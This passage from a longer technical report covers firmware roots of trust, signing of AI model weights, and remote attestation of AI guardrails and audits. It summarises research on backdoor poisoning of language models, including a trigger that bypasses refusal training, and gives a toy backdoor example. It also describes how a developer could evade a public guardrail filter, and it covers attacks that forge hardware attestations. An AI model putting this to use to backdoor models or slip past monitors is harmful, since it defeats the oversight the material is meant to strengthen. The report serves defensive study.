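*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published as NIST Special Publication 800-193, describes how to make computers more resistant to destructive attacks. It covers more than start-up checks because a single computer may contain tens or hundreds of small processors with their own firmware, and damage to one can prevent the whole machine from starting. Manufacturers should therefore protect firmware from unauthorized change, detect corruption when protection fails, and be able to restore a good copy.

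The 2017 draft also distinguishes between authentic and authorized updates. An update is authentic if it comes unaltered from the manufacturer, and authorized if the machine's owner has permitted it. A hospital might reject an authentic update because it has not yet tested the new version with its equipment.

The 2018 guidance is still in use. OpenPROT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of a current open firmware project, and Caliptra both adopt its three principles. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) explains that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra to give data-center chips a common root of trust. These chips include the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most large neural networks.

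Caliptra is a block of circuitry inside the chip it protects. Some computers put their root of trust in a separate chip on the circuit board, but the Caliptra specification warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass such a chip's detection functions. Caliptra's ROM is among the first code to run at power-on. It checks, measures and starts Caliptra's own firmware. Then each stage of the protected chip's firmware fetches the next, checks its signature, measures it and stores the measurement in Caliptra before running it. Caliptra thus supports secure and measured boot in one sequence.

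Caliptra can store only eight measurements before its own firmware starts. If the main chip needs to record more, it must disable attestation until the next complete restart. The machine may still run, but it cannot issue a signed report based on an incomplete record.

The Caliptra specification, now at revision 2.1, describes its scope as "deliberately minimalistic", and the core leaves updates and recovery to other components. The threat model covers attackers who vary the voltage or monitor the chip's electromagnetic emissions, but not those who open the package. It also includes the possibility that the main chip sends Caliptra false measurements, but lists no countermeasure, so the design relies on the code that does the measuring.

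Secure and measured boot establish the identity and order of the code that starts the machine, along with some of its settings. After a successful secure boot, the owner knows that every checked stage had an approved signature. Measured boot records exactly which stages loaded and in which order. But a manufacturer can validly sign a kernel that contains a serious bug. An intruder who exploits that bug an hour after start-up can take over the machine without changing any of the boot measurements.

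### Flaws that nobody can patch

A bug in the kernel is at least repairable, unlike one in the ROM.

In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, which exploits a flaw in the boot ROM of iPhones from the 4S to the X. Someone with physical access to one of these phones could run code that Apple had not approved. A restart ended the effect, but the attacker could run the exploit again, and Apple could not remove the flaw from any phone already in use.

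Apple's next two generations of phone chips had a similar problem. In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published an exploit called usbliter8 for the A12 and A13, the chips in the iPhone XS, XR, 11 and 11 Pro. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026), it lets a person who has the phone run code before any of Apple's signed software loads. Page (2026), in *Researchers drop checkm8-style BootROM exploit for A12 and A13 iPhones*, puts the number of affected devices in the millions and notes that the fix requires a new phone. The A12 went on sale in 2018, so phones with the flaw had been in use for nearly eight years before Paradigm Shift published the exploit.

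Other manufacturers have had the same problem. Kaspersky's *Breaking down the new Qualcomm chip vulnerability* describes a 2026 flaw in the boot ROM of several Qualcomm chips. Qualcomm plans to correct it in future designs but cannot patch existing chips. MITRE's *TID-220* describes an earlier flaw in the Nvidia chip inside the Nintendo Switch, which let people bypass the signature check and run modified firmware. Nintendo could fix it only in newly manufactured consoles.

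All these attacks require physical access, so a phone that stays in its owner's pocket is fairly safe from them. That requirement gives much less protection to a chip that is supposed to restrict its owner. Console owners, for instance, are often the people who want to run modified firmware. Fredenburg's rule chip would be in a similar position, because it is partly meant to restrain AI developers, who have physical access to their own computers. A mistake in its rules would also be as hard to correct as a flaw in a boot ROM.

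A flaw in the ROM also undermines everything that depends on the ROM. Even if the later signature checks are all sound, an attacker who controls the first stage can skip them or replace the code that performs them. The attacker may also be able to falsify the first measurement, and therefore the rest of the record.

### Small fixed code and signed updates

MITRE's catalog of weaknesses lists "Missing Ability to Patch ROM Code" as CWE-1310. MITRE therefore advises chip makers both to make the root of trust immutable and to provide a secure way to patch ROM, two goals that are in tension.

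Designers reconcile them by keeping the permanent part small. A short program that checks one signature has fewer places for mistakes than a full operating system, and engineers can review and test it far more thoroughly before manufacture. The rest of the firmware stays in rewritable memory, where the manufacturer can replace it with any version that has a valid signature. Some designs, such as the OpenTitan chip, also leave room for patches to the ROM itself.

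A signature check alone does not prevent a rollback attack, in which an attacker tries to reinstall an old version of the firmware and use a security hole that a later version repaired. Suppose version 7 repairs a hole in version 6. The manufacturer's signature on version 6 remains valid, so the attacker does not need to forge one.

One common defense uses fuses as a counter. The device has a row of, say, 32 fuses, and its ROM rejects any firmware whose version number is lower than the number of blown fuses. Once version 7 has started successfully, the device blows the seventh fuse, and version 6 then fails the comparison even though its signature is still valid. Because nobody can restore a blown fuse, the minimum version can only go up. Immutability suits this rule because the whole rule is a comparison between two numbers. However, the owner cannot go back either, even if version 7 causes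 a fault that version 6 did not have. Regenscheid's draft mentions a less strict approach that allows a return to an older version if someone physically present approves it, but a dishonest administrator could abuse this. The fuses also run out after 32 steps, so a manufacturer would probably reserve them for security fixes.

Keys must also be replaceable, because anyone who steals the manufacturer's private key can sign malicious firmware that every device will accept. Regenscheid's draft therefore calls for a way to recover, such as a hierarchy in which a well-guarded key can replace the keys in daily use. In Caliptra, the fuses can hold the hash of a list of the owner's public keys, so the owner can switch to another key on the list without changing the fuses. Caliptra's firmware also needs signatures from both the chip's vendor and its owner, so stealing one party's key is not enough.

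The chip's identity is a harder case because it comes from a secret that the factory has fixed permanently. If someone copies that secret before delivery, nobody can replace it. Caliptra therefore leaves two blank 16-byte slots in the fuses, which the buyer can fill with random numbers on receiving the chip. The chip then derives a second identity from both the factory secret and the new numbers. An attacker who has only the factory secret cannot reproduce this second identity. But a second-hand buyer may find both slots already full.

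### Where the chain stops before the weights

Apple describes the iPhone's chain of checks as ending with the kernel. Osborn and Challener describe measured boot as covering the firmware and the operating system's bootloaders. Neither normally covers a neural network's weights, which are in a data file that an application may open hours or months after the machine starts. A server could therefore pass every check in a secure boot and then load altered weights.

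To extend the chain from the kernel to the model, the operating system must check every program in between, including the application that runs the network and its software libraries, before it runs. The application must then hash the weights. It can compare the hash with a signed one and stop if they differ, as in secure boot, or record the hash in a TPM register, as in measured boot. The standing instructions that precede the user's message need the same check.

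The check also has to cover the copy of the weights that the network uses. If the application checks a file on disk and later reads it again, the file may have changed in between. *PCC* (2024), from the security company Trail of Bits, mentions an attack that swaps a model's weights as they load, which a check at start-up would miss. The weights of large models are then usually copied to GPUs, which have their own firmware and need their own chain of checks. Regenscheid's draft makes the same point about disk controllers, explaining that a computer may need several independent roots of trust because its parts come from different manufacturers.

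In *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity*, Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi (2026) survey ways to protect AI on devices such as sensors and vehicles, which often receive their model weights over a network. They point out that a device with only genuine chips can still be compromised if someone has modified or replaced another part. They also treat the weights as needing their own protection, since an attacker may replace them in transit.

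Checking software well beyond start-up is practical when one company controls enough of the system. Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for a phone. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the company's devices will accept only server software it has cryptographically approved, even when the servers are in Google's data centers. Apple also publishes the software so outsiders can inspect it.

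An operator with a complete chain of this kind could satisfy the integrity condition, but not the behavior condition. Before a machine can check the weights, though, it needs a trustworthy hash to compare them with, so somebody has to sign the model.

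## Signing model weights

Signing a model uses the same mathematics as signing firmware, but a model is much larger and usually consists of many files that belong together. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, therefore created a separate format for models in 2025, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025).

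### One signature on a list of hashes

A downloaded model is typically a folder. It holds the weights, often split across several files, a configuration file that describes the network's layers, and a tokenizer, which converts text into numbers. Signing and checking the folder takes four steps:

1. The publisher's software hashes every file.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
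3. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, which leaves the model's own files untouched.
4. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature, hashes the files on the user's disk and compares each result with the manifest.

An attacker who alters the weights would also have to edit the manifest to match, and the signature would then fail.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why older signing methods work poorly for large models. A publisher could pack everything into one file and sign it, but would have to sign and redistribute many gigabytes after changing one line of the configuration. Signing each file separately avoids this, but a user could then combine genuine files that do not belong together.

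| Change after signing | Separate signature on each file | Signed manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the weights | Check fails | Check fails |
| Someone swaps in the configuration file from an older signed version | Every file passes | Check fails |
| Someone deletes the configuration file | Remaining files pass | Check fails |

Red Hat demonstrates the last case with one of IBM's Granite models. After one small file is deleted, the software reports a mismatch.

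The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends the same format. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) adds that separate hashes let a computer process several files at once, and that publishers of extremely large models can hash portions of a file in the same way.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog. IBM signs Granite models but labels the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signed models as their authors uploaded them to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets.

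A signature gives no protection unless someone checks it, and checking has lagged behind signing. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026), companies that run models on servers still have to set up the check themselves. Red Hat ships a tool that verifies signatures before a model starts, but only for deployments that an operator has marked.

Stolen private keys are as dangerous for models as for firmware, so Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the signer logs in and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The service records the signature in a public log, so a company that watches the log can find out if an employee secretly signs a model in its name.

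### Three kinds of claim

CoSAI treats a signature as a way for an identified person or organization to vouch for a statement about a model. The statement can be of three kinds:

| Claim | Example | How a user could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | "This model has this hash" | Hash the files |
| Provenance | "This process made the model from these data" | Repeat the process, if the data are available |
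| Stated property | "This model has this score on this benchmark" | Repeat the benchmark |

The signature proves who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. For integrity claims alone, the user's own check also shows whether the statement is true, and it takes minutes. Few users could repeat the training of a large model, so they must take most provenance claims on trust. CoSAI suggests that users who catch a publisher in a false claim should trust that publisher less. This gives publishers a reason to be honest, but users can respond only after somebody discovers a false claim.

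The same paper concedes that signing "does not inherently guarantee model performance, fairness, or robustness", because these depend on the training and the data, and it tells publishers to test their models as well. Elsewhere it describes a signature less carefully, as a guarantee that nobody has changed the files in a way that alters the model's intended behavior. A signature can show that the files are unchanged, but the model may never have behaved as its publisher intended.

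An integrity claim helps establish that the running weights B are the approved weights A. A stated property may be evidence about how A behaves, but signing it doesn't strengthen that evidence. But if someone proved that a network obeys a rule on every relevant input, a signed claim would be a good way to tie the proof to the exact weights it covers.

### Substituted models and traceable incidents

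Users often download models from third-party sites. CoSAI concludes that signing completely eliminates the risk of such a site altering a model, which is nearly right if the user checks the signature and knows whose to expect. However, NVIDIA instructs users to download its public certificate from the same service that supplies the models. An intruder who controlled that service might be able to replace both the models and the certificate, so a cautious user would confirm the certificate through a separate source.

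A plain hash offers less protection than a signature. As Nesbitt points out in *Signing is for the bad days* (2026), a hash that a user recorded at the first download shows only that the file has not changed since then, not that it was the right file to begin with.

Signed records also help after something has gone wrong. In December 2024 attackers compromised Ultralytics, which makes computer-vision software, and published malicious versions of its package. Nesbitt's *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026) recounts that the first malicious releases came from the project's own release system and carried valid signed records of their origin. The attackers uploaded later releases with a leaked access token, and these had no such records. Investigators could therefore tell that the attackers had used two routes.

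Provenance claims could link models to their training data. If a dataset is found to be corrupt, a company with complete records can look up which of its models used it, and auditors who find a biased model can trace it back to its data. But the first batch of malicious Ultralytics packages passed every check, because the attackers had tampered with them before they were signed.

### Poisoning before the signature

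CoSAI advises publishers to sign models as early as possible, since an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so a model altered before then would still get a valid signature. Signing at the last step of training would not protect against faults in the training data.

Poisoning means planting material in the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers had generally assumed that a poisoner must control a fixed share of the data, which would be impractical for large models because they train on so much text.

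Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The backdoor, harmless in itself, was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

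The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 word fragments, so 250 of them came to 420,000 fragments, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion that the largest models trained on.

In a second experiment, closer to the safeguards that rule-makers care about, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model with eight billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and differed little between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and it did about as well on standard tests of ability as a model trained without poisoned data.

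These results have limits. Anthropic describes the backdoors in the first experiment as simple and the behaviors as low-stakes. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from early training survives the safety training that normally follows, and in another of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened one. A developer may also find the poisoned documents first, but none of these defenses involves the signature.

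The toy network from earlier shows why ordinary testing can miss a backdoor. Suppose it has a third input, t, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not:

s = 3h − 2p − 5t − 1

When t is 0, the score is the same as before, so tests without the trigger cannot detect the change. A plainly harmful request with the trigger scores 3 − 5 − 1 = −3, and the network complies. The developer's signature on these weights would still be valid.

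### Prompts and adapters outside the manifest

A manifest covers only the files that the signer lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examines publishers' common practice of signing the weights or the packaged software but not the templates that arrange instructions and messages into the model's input. People often edit these templates after signing. Checking the partial signature did not stop the attack in the study, but signing the entire release and verifying all of it when the model runs would have.

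The OpenSSF format can include templates, so publishers could close this gap now. The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, is harder to cover because the company that builds a chatbot often writes it long after another company has signed the model. The chatbot company would have to sign the prompt separately.

Adapters cause a similar problem. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behavior without changing its original files. In the common low-rank design, the network replaces a table of weights W with

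W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. B might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A the reverse, which adds up to 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. The file containing W still matches its signature, but the network computes with W′, and an adapter can change a great deal, including the model's safeguards.

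The adapter may also have a valid signature, but separate signatures on the model and adapter do not show that anyone approved using them together. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) note in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that existing systems cannot verify a combination of models, adapters and prompt templates while also verifying each part efficiently. An operator could sign a new manifest for each combination, but would have to repeat this after every change.

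### Compressed copies

People who run models on their own computers usually download a compressed version. The most common method, quantization, stores each weight as a small whole number, often only four bits long, and gives each block of weights a shared scale. Multiplying the two approximates the original weight. This can shrink a 16-gigabyte model to little more than four gigabytes, but it also changes the model's hash, so the original signature does not apply.

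The compressed file often comes from a third party. That party can sign it, but Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the signature proves only who published the file. A dishonest publisher could also sign a tampered version. To confirm that the file came from the signed original, someone has to repeat the compression and compare the hashes.

Liu and Tsai checked whether the compression could be repeated for the 200 most-downloaded repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that use GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. Of the 198 that contained suitable files, none recorded everything needed. The original weights and other source data were available for as many as 148, but all 198 lacked details of the build environment, such as the compiler and the type of processor, for which GGUF has no field.

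These details matter because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. It gets 1.51 − 1.51 = 0 if it rounds after the multiplication, but 0.0029 if it multiplies and subtracts in a single step and rounds only at the end. Both methods are legitimate, but the small difference can lead the software to choose another scale for a block of weights, and changing even one bit changes the hash.

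The problem looks fixable. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four repositories and matched one using only the information on the models' web pages. After they supplied the rounding method and the precision used for each part of the network, seven matched on one common type of processor. They propose that whoever compresses a model should sign a manifest of all the inputs so that others can repeat the compression.

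Repeating the compression would expose tampering at that step, but not weights that were poisoned beforehand, because an honest compression of poisoned weights gives the same result every time. The compressed network also computes a slightly different function from the original, so a proof about the original's behavior would not automatically carry over.

### Between the check and the computation

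The weights may also change after a successful check, so CoSAI recommends checking a model both after downloading it and immediately before loading it. Hashing can slow delivery, but Kliukovkin found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, compared with up to 53% for a separate pass afterwards. In Kliukovkin's proposed design, the server checks the files once, but another program with access to the same storage could alter them later. If only the model program restarts, it reuses the stored files without a new check.

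The CPU usually hashes the weights before the computer copies them to a GPU, so someone able to interfere with the transfer or with the GPU's memory could still change the weights after they pass the check. Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel Labs, propose hashing the weights on the GPU itself, which they estimate would cut the hashing time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds.

A GPU is fast because it does thousands of calculations at once, whereas a standard hash processes a file from beginning to end. The proposal therefore uses a Merkle tree. The GPU splits the weights into pieces, hashes them all in parallel, and then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. If fine-tuning changes one piece out of 1,024, the GPU has to recompute only that piece's hash and the ten above it.

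The design also relies on extending a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine, to the GPU. The 2025 prototype offered faster hashing, but Spoczynski and Melara say that tamper-proof verification and hardware attestation need future Intel hardware. Their sample code also falls short of the design because it hashes the model file on the GPU and then reads the file from disk again to load the model, so the file could change between the two reads. Even a correct version would have to repeat the check to catch later changes in the GPU's memory.

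*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) takes a similar approach, hashing the weights once they are in GPU memory. It ran up to 269 times faster than a CPU version, which makes it practical to check a model before every use. It is meant to catch tampering before the weights reach the GPU, and it assumes that the user's verification software is sound.

That assumption is reasonable for people who run a model themselves. But most people use models on somebody else's servers, where they cannot hash the model files. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that signatures on stored model files do not cover the model's outputs. A remote user who wants to know which weights produced an answer needs evidence from the machine that ran them.

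## Remote attestation: proving what is running

A company that runs an online chatbot may promise that a certain model writes the answers and that a filter checks them first, but users see only the answers and cannot tell whether the company has switched to a cheaper model or turned the filter off. Remote attestation replaces part of this promise with evidence. Hardware in the company's server signs a statement of which software the server has loaded, and the user's computer checks the statement.

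The hardware is usually a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor. The server's owner chooses which program to load into the TEE but should not be able to read or change the program's data while it runs. As Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues explain in *PAL\*M* (2026), newer TEEs such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can hold an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Some NVIDIA GPUs have a matching protected mode, so even a large language model can run with this protection.

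### From a random number to a signed statement

Suppose a hospital wants to confirm that a remote server is running a particular program. The usual procedure, which Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, has four steps:

1. The TEE measures the program when it loads, by hashing the exact contents placed in its memory.
2. The hospital's computer sends the server a fresh random number.
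3. The hardware puts the measurement and the random number into a statement and signs it with a private key that ordinary software cannot read.
4. The hospital's computer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old attestation. Without it, the operator could run the promised program on Monday, save its attestation and install something else on Tuesday. Monday's attestation would still have a valid signature and the right measurement.

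As with measured boot, somebody has to know which measurement to expect. If the program's source code is public, anyone can work out the expected value by building the program and hashing the result, as long as the same source always produces exactly the same file. If the code is secret, the expected value has to come from the company, and a match shows only that the server is running the version the company named.

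The checking software needs protection too. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out that this software must read complicated data from a machine that has not yet been verified, in a different format for each kind of TEE. A bug in the code for one format could let an attacker take over the checks for all of them, so the paper proposes running that code in a sandbox.

Xie and colleagues state the general limit of attestation, which is that it "proves code identity, not benignity". For ordinary software, proving the first can come close to proving the second. Their system protects routers, services that forward an AI agent's requests to model providers. A dishonest router could read everything that passes through it and change the commands in a model's reply. They moved the message-handling part into a TEE and kept it to 851 lines of code, written to pass each message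 on unchanged. When they planted ten faults in the system to test reviewers, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

Once someone has read those lines and confirmed what they do, every user can verify from a matching measurement that the same lines are running. The attestation then supports a conclusion about behavior, because the program is as readable as the heater's. A model's weights can be measured too, but nobody can read them in the same way.

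### Adding the answer to the statement

A measurement from start-up identifies the program but not anything it later produced. Attestations therefore have a field for data that the program supplies, and a chatbot can use it to hold

d = Hash(x, r)

where x is the user's message and r is the response. The toy hash from measured boot, the remainder after division by 97, shows how this works. If the message is 21 and the response is 43, the program joins them to make 2143, which leaves a remainder of 9, and the hardware signs the 9. If the operator changes the response to 44 on its way to the user, the user's computer joins 21 and 44, gets 10 and detects the mismatch.

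The program itself calculates d, so a dishonest program could supply the hash of a response it never produced. The measurement rules this out if the user knows that the measured code always hashes the real message and response. Developers can use the same field for records of an AI agent's actions.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) apply this method to a guardrail, a filter on what an AI agent does. They consider a developer who offers an agent online and claims to run a well-known public guardrail on everything it does. Users cannot inspect the agent because its instructions are a trade secret, so they cannot tell whether the developer has misconfigured the guardrail or left it out.

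The solution is a public wrapper program that contains the filter. The TEE measures the wrapper as it loads. The developer adds the private agent afterwards, so the measurement does not cover it. The agent can reach a language model only through the wrapper, which applies the filter to inputs, outputs and the agent's tool use. A user who receives an attestation with the right measurement therefore knows that the filter ran, without learning anything about the agent.

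Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's TEE service, Nitro Enclaves. They then tampered with it in three ways:

| Alteration | Check that failed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the filter's code | Measurement | 10 of 10 |
| A random byte of the attestation | Signature | 100 of 100 |
| The response shown to the user | Hash of message and response | 100 of 100 |

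Perfect scores are what the cryptography predicts, so these tests mainly confirm that the software carries out the checks correctly.

The protection slowed the system by about 25 to 38%. In one test, the average time to generate a response rose from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds. Producing the attestation took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 0.005 seconds. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run the same agent, mainly because everything inside the TEE has to fit in memory. A business could easily afford the resulting $138 or so a month, but a hobbyist might not, when the ordinary server costs about $7.50.

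The filter, Llama Guard 3, performed much worse than the attestation. It is a language model with eight billion weights that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On a public set of conversations, it flagged 54% of the unsafe examples, and only 59% of the messages it flagged were unsafe. The attestation would still have been valid for the unsafe messages the filter missed, because the promised filter would have run on them. A second filter, which checks facts by searching the web, caught 81% of false statements but also rejected 39% of true ones.

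Jin and colleagues warn that their proof "should not yet be interpreted or advertised as proof of safety". They are concerned about deliberate evasion as well as honest errors. The filter has to be public so that users can compute its measurement, but this also lets a dishonest developer practice evading it on a private copy. An agent that gives financial news could then mislead its users while presenting a valid proof for every message. The unmeasured agent might also interfere with the wrapper if it can run commands inside the TEE, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only text instructions.

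The test system had two further gaps. The filter model and the agent's main model, GPT-5.1, both ran on outside services, so the attestation covered the code that called those services but not the model weights that produced the answers. In the version for the messaging app Telegram, the signed hash covered only the response, so a genuine "yes, that is safe" could pass as the answer to a different question. A developer could close the first gap by running the models on protected GPUs and the second by including the message in the hash, but neither change would improve the filter's recall.

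Jin and colleagues expect most users to rely on experts to decide which filters are good enough. They are probably right, but the experts would need trustworthy test results.

### Attested test scores

Publishers can already sign a claim that their model got a certain score on a test, but the signature proves only who made the claim. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside a TEE, so that the hardware attests to the result.

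The design also addresses mutual distrust. An AI company does not want to give its weights to an auditor, and the auditor does not want to give the company the test questions, because the company could train on them. Each side first checks the TEE's attestation and then sends it their material encrypted. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, which goes into a public log. When a user wants to talk to the model, another TEE loads it, compares its hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Every answer comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the score.

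This prevents the company from inventing a score, or from testing one model and then serving another under the same score. It may also prevent honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On the toxic conversation benchmark, the model gave toxic answers to 12 of the 500 prompts (2.4%). Amazon's TEE had no GPU, so the model produced fewer than two word fragments a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and 100,000 fragments cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. Most of this 48-fold difference came from using a CPU, and the TEE roughly doubled the cost again. Schnabl and colleagues expect that protected GPUs could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

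Limited memory also forced Schnabl and colleagues to test a compressed copy of the model. The TEE can attest that the copy came from the original, and they suggest that an audit of the copy can stand in for an audit of the full model. But the copy may be only a rough substitute. It answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, while the uncompressed model answered 58.9%. They attribute the gap to the compression and to a different limit on input length.

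PAL\*M, built by Chantasantitam and colleagues, uses an Intel TEE and a protected NVIDIA H100 GPU, so the model doesn't have to run on the slower CPU. Its attestation of a test contains hashes of the model, tokenizer, test data and score, and a separate attestation from the GPU. It can also attest training, fine-tuning, compression and conversations. An operator can chain these attestations, for example to show that an answer came from a model fine-tuned on a particular dataset.

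Training data are often too large for the TEE's memory, so they stay on an ordinary disk, where the operator could change a record between the check and its use. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it. Training software reads records in random order, so the system combines the hashes by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order. Records with hashes 3, 5 and 7 always give 105, and if someone changes the second record so that its hash becomes 6, the result is 126. (The real system uses enormous numbers and hashes each record together with its position, so it can also detect a swap.)

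Hashing the data with the slower of two methods raised the running time of a general-knowledge test of Llama 3.1 from 7.8 to 8.8 minutes. The proportional increase was much larger for a single answer, which took 43 seconds with attestation instead of 15, mainly because the program had to hash the whole model first. In a conversation of 50 questions, that extra time was spread across the answers, and the total rose only from 227 to 256 seconds.

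| System | What the attestation links | What can go wrong despite a valid attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | Filter code, message and response | The filter misses a harmful message |
| Attestable Audits | Model, test and score, then each answer | The model fails on a prompt outside the test |
| PAL\*M | Inputs and outputs of training, testing or use | The operator shows only the most favorable of several answers |

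The last problem arises because language models usually choose word fragments partly at random. An operator could generate ten answers to the same question, each with a genuine attestation, and send the user only the best one. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest making the user's random number expire, which leaves less time for repeated attempts, and asking for attestations of whole conversations.

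### How much 500 prompts can establish

Suppose a model passes all 500 prompts in an attested test, and the auditor drew them at random from the kind of prompts the model will receive. A model that fails on a share p of such prompts has a probability of

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰

of passing them all. For p = 0.006, this is about 5%. The result is therefore good evidence that the model fails less than 0.6% of the time. But a service that answers a million prompts a day could have a failure rate just below that and still fail almost 6,000 times a day.

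This estimate applies only to prompts like those in the test. People who want a model to misbehave search for prompts that make it do so, and results from 500 random prompts are weak evidence of what they will find. The toy network with a backdoor could also pass the test, and its attested score would be accurate.

Attestation therefore gives remote users good evidence for the integrity condition and lets them trust that the published score came from a test of the approved weights, but it does not establish the behavior condition.

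### A genuine attestation from another machine

A matching measurement identifies software, but many machines can run the same software. A user might check the attestation of a trustworthy server and then unknowingly send private data to a different machine. Designers try to prevent this by including the encryption key for the user's connection in the signed data, so the attestation applies only to that connection.

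Proving what a remote machine is running is difficult. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the standard encryption for internet traffic. The researchers examined seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection. Affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. The standard's working group is now adding formal verification to its process.

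### Forged attestations

All these systems also assume that the hardware never signs a false statement. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a program that checks security protocols to prove that someone who controls the server's software cannot forge or reuse PAL\*M's attestations without detection. Their proof assumes that the hardware works as described, and it excludes physical attacks.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published such an attack, called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server with trusted status (Chuang, Seto et al., *TEE.fail*, 2026). With that key, they could sign attestations for programs running outside any TEE. They also extracted other secret keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

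The attack also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that NVIDIA's system relies on the protected virtual machine on the CPU. Chuang and colleagues presented another computer's GPU attestation as their own and ran AI software with no TEE protection while passing the check. According to The Hacker News (2025), there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

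The chip makers did not dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirms the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures. Intel has also indicated that an update cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Some services have responded by accepting attestations only from machines in known secure data centers, or only from processors on an approved list.

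The chip makers' position makes sense for a hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company and trusts that company's physical security. It makes much less sense when the machine's owner is under suspicion. For example, a regulator might want an AI company to attest which model runs in its own data center, but the company's staff have physical access to every server there.

Researchers published several more attacks in 2026, and two of them do not require anyone to open the server:

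| Attack | Made public | What the attacker needs | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access | Forged attestations from Intel machines |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the server's software and firmware | Forged attestations from AMD machines |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Control of the software and brief physical access | An untrusted virtual machine passes as trusted on Intel |
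| Mior | November 2026 | Control of the software and firmware, and a device such as a graphics card | A malicious virtual machine passes as a harmless one on AMD |

The equipment for DDRop costs under $200. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack of its type that can alter data on an up-to-date Intel TDX system, whereas earlier ones could only read data.

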